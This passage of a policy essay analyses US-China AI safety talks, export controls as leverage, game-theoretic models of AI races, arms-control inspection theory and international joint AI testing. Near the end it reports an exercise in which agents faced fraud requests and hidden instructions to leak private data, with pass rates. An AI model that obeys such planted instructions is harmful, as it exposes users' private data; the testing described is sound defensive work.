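About nine officials from each side met on 14 May. The Japan Times (2024) reported that both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The White House (2024) then published the American summary of the meeting, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the summary published by the Chinese government.

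| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Tone** | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| **Subject** | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk | AI risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern |
| **Main message** | AI has to be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries are to benefit from it | AI should serve people, and the United Nations should lead in governing it |
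| **Complaint** | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on AI |
| **What comes next** | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that the White House did not explain what misuse it meant. The Chinese summary does not mention chips either, but Beijing had often attacked the export controls in similar terms. Neither government announced an agreement, and they held no further official talks on AI safety for two years.

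American analysts have since blamed the makeup of the delegations. Singer says the United States brought technical experts while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give a similar account, but they also say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's summary supports. The published delegations look more balanced than these accounts suggest. Besides diplomats, China sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its internet regulator and its economic planning agency, while the two leading Americans were policy officials. These affiliations do not show who spoke or how much each delegate knew.

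MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials next time. That would help with the mismatch in expertise but not the disagreement over the agenda. The Americans had ruled out discussing any easing of export controls, and the Chinese brought up the controls anyway. Perhaps China regarded safety talks mainly as a way to get chips. Or it may have believed, as many Chinese participants in the debate say they do, that export controls and AI safety are one subject. One meeting is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

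### A promise with nothing to gain by breaking it

In Lima in November 2024, six months after the Geneva meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only joint commitment on AI of that period. The United States had made the commitment alone in 2022, and the State Department had pressed China and Russia to match it, according to a Reuters report carried by DT Next. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, gives the Geneva meeting some credit for a later agreement.

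MacCarthy and Schonander take the nuclear statement as a model. In their reading, each government had its own reasons for restraint, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The governments negotiated over when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it.

The promise not to let a machine decide on nuclear war may have been possible because a state would probably gain nothing by breaking it, and might lose. A leader who broke it would risk starting a nuclear war by accident and would give up personal control of the country's most dangerous weapons. The promise therefore needs no inspectors or penalties. A state that broke a limit on training more powerful models, however, might gain a great deal. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, calls the nuclear case "a class of one", since he can think of no other military use of AI that both countries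 would willingly give up.

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi went somewhat further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Washington moved that same week to restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, so tighter controls did not prevent a statement on safety. But a rule that a human must approve a major operation still lets armed forces use AI to plan it, choose targets and guide weapons. McGuire's point still largely holds, because neither country has given up much military advantage.

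### Pressure instead of payment

McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. Like MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants talks that deal only with safety and leave out export controls. Unlike them, he thinks such talks will achieve little until Beijing has a stronger reason to negotiate. In his view, Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists misusing AI, and see safety talks as a way to obtain technology.

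He also thinks China's history makes it wary of arms control. Some of its military strategists believe that concessions to Washington helped bring down the Soviet Union. China also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. McGuire says American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests nine months after it.

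McGuire sees three options for changing Beijing's position:

- Washington could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up, and hope that it kept any agreement and did not turn its new abilities against the United States.
- It could apply "maximum pressure", closing the loopholes through which Chinese companies buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture advanced chips.
- It could change nothing and wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to do what the missile crisis did.

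He thinks maximum pressure is the only responsible policy. Before the presidents met in May 2026, he estimated that China was eight months behind and that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He also says that models double in capability every four months, which would make an eight-month lead a fourfold gap and a 24-month lead a 64-fold gap. If China faced a gap that large, he argues, it would find even modest limits on American AI worth negotiating for. He expects China would then comply because it feared that superior American models would detect a breach and that Washington would retaliate.

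McGuire's estimate depends on how much China needs foreign chips. He expected Chinese companies to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese developers can use more than that, because they also import, rent and smuggle chips. McGuire regards these supplies as loopholes that Washington chooses to leave open, so his forecast of a longer lead assumes that Washington can close them.

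Although McGuire would keep chips off the agenda, he relies on chip controls to change what China does about safety, which is linkage through a threat instead of a reward. A penalty ordinarily ends when the target complies, but McGuire does not want Washington to help China develop advanced AI even after an agreement. If the controls reduce China's payoff by 4 a year whether or not it signs, they give it no additional reason to sign. China's only direct reward would be the limits on American AI.

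So the plan depends on Washington accepting such limits when it is two years ahead and has the least to fear from China. McGuire says little about why it would. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear lead weakens the temptation to race, but the state that is behind may still race while the leader pauses.

Pressure may also confirm Chinese officials' suspicions about the motives behind safety talks. In a column carried by Jewish World Review in September 2026, Catherine Thorbecke wrote that China no longer needed convincing that AI is risky. Monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI had risen by about 60 per cent in under a year. But officials still had to be persuaded that safety "is not another name for holding China back". An American government that tightened chip controls and described them as a route to a safety agreement would make them harder to persuade.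 MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks themselves to limit what Chinese models can do.

Some American arguments for dialogue have the same drawback. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who said that talks help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and perhaps exploit them. This argument may win support in Washington for talks, but it also gives Chinese experts a reason to say less in them.

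McGuire could answer that Beijing already distrusts American motives, so pressure does little further harm to goodwill, and that the superpowers reached nuclear agreements without ever helping each other's weapons programmes. The nuclear comparison is fair up to a point, but by his own account those agreements came from fear after a shared crisis rather than from a widening American lead. Economic sanctions also have a mixed record of changing what other governments do.

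### Doubts about chip controls as leverage

Offering chips or threatening to withhold them assumes that China cannot do without American chips for long. The Chatham House commentary *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) disputes this, though it does not discuss safety deals as such. Smugglers have reportedly moved chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers can also improve their models by making algorithms more efficient, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. And a country can gain a good deal from AI by spreading smaller models through its economy, which doesn't require the most advanced chips.

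The point about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because American companies can use more efficient methods too, and run them on many more chips. Efficiency therefore raises what China can do without necessarily narrowing the gap. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. Smuggling matters more, because it reduces both what China would give for legal access to chips and what it would lose if Washington took that access away.

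Chatham House also criticises the United States for repeatedly changing its policy. Biden introduced a rule to restrict the worldwide spread of American chips. Trump scrapped it in May 2025, then allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 with a 25 per cent tariff while Congress worked on tighter controls. This inconsistency may harm a safety bargain more than the leaks do. Beijing would have to believe that Washington would keep allowing chip sales if China complied, and that the next president or Congress wouldn't stop them for an unrelated reason.

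China has shown that it does not want to depend on such promises. Brookings reports that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but that Chinese companies had bought none by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. MacCarthy thinks that Chinese leaders prefer a temporary gap in capability to permanent dependence, and that export controls only speed up their search for substitutes.

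An older objection is that export controls should not be up for negotiation at all. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments historically never treated them as bargaining chips. Governments adjusted the controls when a threat, a technology or an adversary's behaviour changed, and coordinated with allies so that no country could profit by selling what another had refused to sell. If Washington traded the controls away for promises on AI safety, allied governments might wonder why their own companies had given up sales.

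Chatham House wants the United States and its partners to control several things at once, including training compute, access to models and the use of cloud services. That might restore some of the leverage that chips are losing, but many governments would have to agree, and the controls would take time to build. McGuire's longer lead would also take time, and would help only if the two countries could negotiate and implement an agreement before either took a decisive step.

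## Is the AI race decided once or in many steps?

A trade penalty deters a breach only if it outweighs what a state can gain before its rival responds. If one decisive AI system will settle the race, a state may gain almost everything at once. If AI advances through many smaller steps, a breach brings less at any one moment and the rival has time to respond. Some models treat the race as a single choice, others as a long series of choices, and a few as many rounds of competition that end in one decisive event.

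### A single choice can still end in restraint

Abraham and colleagues start with the single choice described in the first section. Suppose first place is worth 100 (A) and second place 20 (B). If either country accelerates, both face an expected loss of 10 from catastrophe (c). A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first (x).

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. The extra chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.2 × 80 = 16. This exceeds c by 6, so each country does better by accelerating alone than under joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c were 20, a country that accelerated alone would be 4 worse off than under joint restraint, and the game would be a trust dilemma, in which joint restraint can last.

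In the one-time game of Roussel and colleagues, whether a state pauses depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely. Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology. By the game's formulas, once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, each state prefers to pause if its rival does. Catastrophe must be about 8.9 times as bad before a state prefers to pause while its rival races. Between these thresholds, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

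Roussel and colleagues do not include trade, but a trade penalty would fit easily into their formulas. If a state that raced alone also lost trade worth a tenth of a safe victory, the figure of 1.6 would fall to about 0.8. A small penalty has a large effect because the danger of catastrophe has already removed most of the gain from racing. The calculation assumes that the winner cannot escape the penalty. A penalty worth a tenth of a safe victory may also require the loss of a great deal of trade.

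A one-time game cannot show how long restraint would last. Roussel and colleagues leave a game played over time to future work, but they expect pausing to make sense until a state would gain less from further safety work than from getting ahead of its rival.

### Many rounds before one finish line

Abraham and colleagues think AGI will probably come through a series of investments, which governments and companies can revise as they learn. Their second model therefore has many rounds. In each round, both countries choose a baseline or an accelerated path. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and they play again. With probability 1 − p it arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-time game, and the race ends.

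In every round without AGI, the countries also earn a payoff from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C if both stay on the baseline path and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

In the simplest version, each country picks one path and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Joint restraint is then stable if

**((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F**

The second bracket is the net gain from accelerating alone in the one-time game, which is 6 in the example. The fraction divides this gain by the average number of rounds before AGI. When p is 0.9, that average is nine, so joint restraint has to be worth more than 6/9, or about 0.67, extra in each round. When p is 0.5, the average is one, so joint restraint has to be worth more than 6 extra in that round.

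A country that accelerates may also earn more from ordinary AI products, which makes this condition harder to meet. If the earnings match the scores in the first section's table, C is 3 and F is 5, so C − F is −2 and restraint fails at every value of p.

Linked trade could close the gap. If the two countries trade only while both hold back, trade raises C and leaves F unchanged. This is an inference from the model by Abraham and colleagues, who do not discuss linked trade.

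| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Average rounds until AGI | C − F must be more than | Trade needed per round if C is 3 and F is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | 100 | 0.06 | 2.06 |
| **0.9** | 10 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| **0.5** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **0.1** | 1.1 | 54 | 56 |

Restraining a government that expects AGI in about two rounds takes three times as much trade as restraining one that expects it in about ten. The two rival governments may well disagree about the timing, and the threat of losing trade has to restrain the one that expects AGI sooner. The model also excludes ordinary earnings after AGI arrives. This is equivalent to assuming that the winner escapes any later trade penalty. If the loser could still withhold trade after AGI arrives, less trade would be needed beforehand.

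### Answering a breach before the finish

In the calculation above, a country whose rival accelerates carries on at the baseline speed and does nothing. Abraham and colleagues also consider a trigger strategy, in which both countries accelerate permanently after either one does. Restraint then holds if

**c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)**

The left side is the loss from a breach, which combines the danger of catastrophe with lower ordinary earnings until AGI arrives. The right side is the gain. A breaching country has a head start for only one round, so its better chance of coming first helps only if AGI arrives in that round. It also earns more from ordinary AI products during the round.

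If D is 1 and the other figures are unchanged, the loss is 28 and the gain is 5.2 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.5, the loss is 12 and the gain is 10. The loss exceeds the gain in both cases, so restraint holds without any trade, although it failed in both when the countries could not respond. With D at 1, it fails only when p is below about 0.39, because AGI is then likely to arrive before the rival can react.

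If the governments see no danger (c is zero), trade becomes useful again. Restraint still holds at a p of 0.9. At 0.75 it fails by 1, and trade worth about 0.45 a round would sustain it, even if the rival could withdraw that trade only from the following round. At 0.5 it fails by 8, and the trade would have to be worth more than 16 a round. On these figures, linkage helps most when AGI is neither close nor far away, because countries can restrain each other without trade if AGI is far away and have few rounds left in which to withhold anything if it is close.

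Abraham and colleagues keep p, the chance of AGI, constant, though they acknowledge that it might rise as research accumulates. Their results also depend on defining AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, with payoffs unlike those of current systems, which is why A is a single large prize. If AI became more powerful gradually, much of A would arrive as ordinary earnings in each round, and a state would gain less from a breach in any one round.

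### A race with no finish line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyze AI competition without a finish line. They start from a September 2026 call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily for this purpose.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or public preparedness, rises at a constant speed s between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold, but once the more capable firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold, and it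 continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. The firms are "pacing" when they develop at speed s and stay level with the threshold.

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective risk, the constant risk that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as the actual risks do. They then look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold.

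| Effective risk | What can last | If α = 2, β = 1 and s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − s)(α − β)** | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Above (1 − s)α** | Only pacing | Above 1 |

When both firms race, their profits grow faster than under joint pacing by (1 − s)(α − β). If the risk is lower than this, both prefer the race and there is no restraint to enforce, which Oye calls deadlock. If the risk is higher, both would prefer to pace. But a firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − s)α, so when the risk is between these two values, racing is still the best reply to racing. Above the higher value, a firm in the lead does better by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows, so a permanent race cannot last.

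In one of the paper's examples, the effective risk is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. Each firm's payoff is worth 0.40 times its starting profit if both pace and about 0.34 times if both race. Both firms would be better off pacing together, but neither can bring that about alone.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If s were 0.9 in the table, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Starting late makes pacing harder, because firms already far above the threshold would rather keep racing than wait a long time for safety to catch up.

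The threat of a race can also sustain pacing. Suppose both firms follow a trigger strategy, pacing until one of them speeds up and then racing. When the risk is low enough for racing to be a credible punishment, Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to a permanent race at every point. Speeding up first no longer brings the usual gain, because the rival sees the change and responds at once.

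Trade could extend this result to lower risks. At a constant risk of 0.3 in the example, racing is worth about 0.43 and pacing 0.40, so pacing fails. If pacing also brought trade worth 9 per cent of AI profits, which the rival would cut off as soon as a race began, pacing would be the better choice. Fudenberg and Koh do not make this calculation. The calculation assumes that trade grows with AI profits, because a fixed amount of soybean sales would matter less as those profits rose.

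They model firms but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government might mind its rival's progress almost as much as it values its own, which would bring β close to α. Each side would then gain very little from racing together, and pacing would be possible even at a low risk. The assumption that no lead ever leaves the rival unable to respond is more doubtful. If one advance could leave a rival unable to respond, the model would apply only to the period before that advance.

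### When progress is hidden

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay of L. A firm can then race in secret while its rival continues to pace. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead of L(1 − s), which the rival cannot remove by starting to race.

Whether this ruins pacing depends on the risk. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay. Between the two cutoffs, it survives delays up to a certain length, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any delay. In the example with a risk of 0.9, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.61 units of time if that risk is constant above the threshold. A racing firm could more than triple its profit in that time if its rival stood still.

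They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators follow their research. States would need some equivalent, because a race that proceeds in many steps can resemble a one-time decision if neither side sees the steps until several have passed.

### How repetition can make rivalry worse

Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND in June. Root's model begins with a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation begin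 to appear only when Root includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to others.

This fits the folk theorem, under which patient players may cooperate or remain rivals. If a lead in one round helps a state in the next, more rounds also give each side more reason to seek an early lead.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people can fall into this pattern quickly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more at once, but it raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Each pair played at least five rounds, and each later round had a one-in-five chance of being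 the last.

Different groups faced a maximum setback risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants often made unsafe choices even at 90 per cent, and the groups at 60 and 90 per cent did not differ significantly. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, but their rival's last choice did. For a participant who was level in the race and had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Participants who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead.

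Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses, so the patterns need further testing. The setback also fell on one participant, while an AI catastrophe could harm both states. Still, the results show a weakness of reciprocity. Participants who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later, and a government that answers racing with racing can prolong a race as easily as deter one. In a linked agreement, trade can therefore help keep two states in a pattern of restraint only once they have reached it.

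*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that learn more about a technology in each period and decide whether to deploy it, deploy a safer but less capable version, or wait. A capable, hostile state that is slightly behind may be especially willing to cut corners on safety, because otherwise it has no chance of winning. Once it catches up, the shared risk can fall.

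They also find that safety research sometimes increases the total risk, because a state deploys a more powerful version in response than it would otherwise have dared to. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that faster safety progress favours restraint. The results differ largely because Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose how fast to develop, while the states in the other model choose how dangerous a version to deploy. An agreement that limited only the speed of development would still let states choose a more dangerous version.

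### Paying a rival with technology

An earlier model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also preliminary, comes closer to issue linkage. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leading state could persuade a laggard to leave the race by sharing some of its technology. In each period, the two states decide whether to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. A state that reaches some unknown level of knowledge achieves "transformative AI", which permanently benefits that state and harms the loser.

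Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader gives it an older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both return to the race. Neither knows which discovery will be decisive, so there is no known last round from which cooperation could unravel.

A deal in which the leader pays the laggard to stop research can break down, because the leader keeps making discoveries and the gap widens. Suppose that once the laggard is five discoveries behind, it can no longer compete, so the leader stops paying. A laggard that is four behind can foresee this and returns to research while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and has no reason to pay when the gap is four, and the same reasoning applies to three and two. The deal may survive if discoveries come slowly enough, because the payments then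 last a long time. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant, so the laggard can always return to the race.

This complicates the earlier objection to using chips as a reward. Chips can raise China's gain from a breach, but by Stafford and Trager's reasoning they also keep China close enough to give Washington a reason to honour the bargain. Ordinary trade falls between a payment and a technology deal. It does not keep a laggard close in AI, but the leader also benefits from it and so would lose something by ending it.

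Whether the deal works depends on the size of the gap. In one example, each discovery has a one-in-ten chance of being decisive, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. The deal works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loss from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap because the leader is no longer worried enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain easier, since the leader shares to protect itself against losing. In the earlier trade examples, a larger prize always made a bargain harder.

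The laggard also has to concede much more in this bargain than in a mutual pause, because it must accept that the other state will reach transformative AI first. China might accept this in return for commercial technology if it believed it was going to lose the race anyway, but probably not if it regarded American control of such a system as a threat to its survival.

### Dividing a bargain into small steps

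In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling advised parties who do not trust each other to divide a large bargain into a series of small ones. Each party then risks little at a time and has a reason to keep its word, so that the later bargains can go ahead.

Shorter rounds can make an agreement hold that would otherwise fail. In the earlier AI agreement, a state gained 10 from a breach and then lost 2 a year. At a yearly discount factor of 0.8, those losses were worth only 8, so the agreement failed. If the gain instead builds up evenly over the year and the rival can respond after three months, the state gains only 2.5 before the response and then loses 0.5 a quarter. At the equivalent quarterly discount factor of about 0.95, those losses are worth about 8.7, so the agreement holds. If the whole gain of 10 came at once, it would still exceed the losses, and responding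 sooner would not be enough.

A modest trade link can also support a large bargain if the states carry out the bargain in steps. Suppose two states agree to give up a set of dangerous AI projects. Each loses 60 by giving up its own projects and gains 100 from the other's restraint, for a net gain of 40. If they act all at once, a state that cheats avoids the loss of 60. The trade agreement in the earlier example can't deter this, because it only works against one-time gains of up to 13.

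The states could divide the bargain into ten equal steps, in each of which a state gives up 6 and receives 10. A state that skips the first step keeps 6 but loses a net gain of 4 in each of the nine that follow. If the states discount future gains only lightly, this loss deters cheating at the first step. But both states would skip the tenth step because there are no later gains to lose, and by backward induction they would also skip the ninth and every step before it.

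Trade can protect the last step, because a saving of 6 is well below the limit of 13. Once the last step is secure, the earlier ones hold too. Five steps of 12 would also work, but four steps of 15 would not. The trade relationship must be large enough to cover the biggest single step, but it can be far too small to cover the whole bargain.

The AI race may not divide so evenly. Suppose each state gives up 2 by complying at each of the first nine steps and 42 at the last, because the last step means giving up a system that could be decisive. The threat of losing trade cannot deter cheating at that step. Both states expect the agreement and the trade tied to it to collapse there, so they gain nothing by complying at the ninth step, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation at every earlier step. They could save the first nine steps by leaving the last one out of the agreement, but that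 would leave the most dangerous project unrestricted.

Cooperation is easier to sustain if nobody knows which step will be decisive. Suppose that cheating on any step saves 2 and brings some chance of a decisive prize worth another 40. The trade link deters cheating as long as that chance is no higher than 27.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, a state expects to gain only 6 by cheating. Restraint can then last for many steps, but it would fail once signs of a breakthrough raised the chance above 27.5 per cent. If both governments could predict when that would happen, they would again have a known last round.

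Governments can choose how often they meet and how much to raise a limit on training. They have less control over how much more capable the next system will be. An agreement could allow slightly larger training runs after each set of joint safety tests, much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model advance only as fast as safety does. But a new training method might produce a large jump in capability without a larger run, and neither government could divide that jump into steps afterward. Even small, predictable steps protect a state only if, before taking each one, it can find out whether its rival kept to the previous one.

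## Can a breach be seen and answered in time?

In the running example, the threat of losing both AI cooperation and trade deterred a breach because the rival noticed within a year. At a discount factor of 0.8, a state that broke both agreements gained 13 and lost 24. If the rival instead takes two years to notice secret work on AI, the state can cheat on AI alone in the first year, gaining 10, and on both issues in the second, gaining 13. Those gains are worth 20.4 today, while the loss, which now starts a year later, is worth only 19.2. The threat no longer deters a breach, although neither the AI prize nor the value of trade has changed. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could exploit hidden progress in much the same way.

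### How much inspectors can safely see

A government could shorten the delay by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Governments have rarely accepted such inspections of their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection has to reveal enough to show the other side that a state is complying, but may also reveal where the state is weak. A rival that learns this may prefer exploiting the weakness to keeping the agreement.

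In their model, one state may arm in secret and another watches it. The watching state can offer a settlement or take a costly step such as sanctions, an arms build-up or war. The other state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm. It has no reason to arm in secret if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k**

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one round, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined gain from an agreement, W is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the most the watching state can offer for compliance, weighted by the chance that cheating is detected, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

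In an invented example, a state values continued cooperation at 40 and winning the race at 100, with a discount factor of 0.95 per round. A secret effort to win costs 1 per round and has a 10 per cent chance of success in each. A 14 per cent chance of detection per round is then enough to deter the state from trying. If the effort is three times as likely to succeed in a round and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to 61 per cent. A limit on AI would therefore need closer monitoring the faster a secret project could finish.

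Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections had no side effects, some level of imperfect inspection would always make an agreement possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspections, cheating would only start the arms race that would have happened without an agreement, so the cheater's rival would lose nothing by trying an agreement first.

More intrusive inspections give the inspecting state more information that it could use in a conflict. An inspector who confirmed that a data centre was not training a forbidden model might also learn how to disable the centre or steal the weights of other models. Beyond some point, the inspecting state would rather use such information than keep the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow as much openness as the other state needs to be assured of its compliance.

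A state may turn inspectors away to hide something other than a breach, as in Coe and Vaynman's case of Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies concluded, largely by assumption, that the programmes were continuing, and the United States invaded in 2003.

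### Why AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the severity of this trade-off depends partly on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. They applied these two tests to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

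| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships: states watch from outside or limit inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber and space weapons: almost no agreements |

The great powers limited their battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because spies could tell a warship under construction from a merchant ship. A nuclear plant can make fuel for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accepted this because inspectors would learn little about the rest of their armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but did not mention any wider danger to security.

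Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right cell, which they call the "dead zone". Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and a government that disclosed the code might expose other weapons and commercial products that use it. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be too late if the act gave a rival a decisive advantage.

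Their pessimism applies mainly to limits on military uses. A limit on the size of training runs would cover both civilian and military training, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. But inspectors would still have to distinguish training from the everyday use of models on the same chips, and many of those chips serve customers who expect their data to stay private.

### What governments have tested together

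Joint safety evaluations are a much milder form of inspection, and several governments already run them. Their AI testing institutes formed an international network in 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

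The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first exercise in late 2024. They ran easy public tests on Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, to compare methods rather than look for dangers. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model's scores on school mathematics problems at first differed by more than five percentage points, because the institutes had set different limits on the length of answers and their software read the answers differently. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the other two. On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 in the British trial, 77.5 in the Singaporean one and 82.7 in the American one, where testers had put more work into the instructions.

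Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, which covered hacking skills and safeguards in ten languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human reviewers found errors in the automated grading, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Reviewers also needed more detailed grading rules because they could interpret the same answer differently.

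*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third and larger exercise on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Eight countries and the European Commission took part, but not the United States. Some tasks asked the agents to commit fraud, and others contained hidden instructions to leak private data. Of the two models tested, one passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other about 23 per cent, though some failures were technical. AI judges disagreed with human judges in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. In separate hacking tests, the agents ran into bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their abilities.

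South Korea and Singapore also ran their own test of whether agents leak sensitive data during everyday tasks (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

China took part in none of these exercises, although the second and third included tests in Mandarin. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the network left China out at the start. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment, it describes as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. China was still not a member of the network in July 2026.

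Individual researchers cooperate much more. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country.

The network has since moved towards purely technical work. In December 2025 its members confirmed a new name without the word "safety" and a focus on the science of measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. This shift might make it easier for China to join. But NIST (2026), which houses the American testing centre, says the centre will advocate for American interests in the network.

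### What a shared test can and cannot reveal

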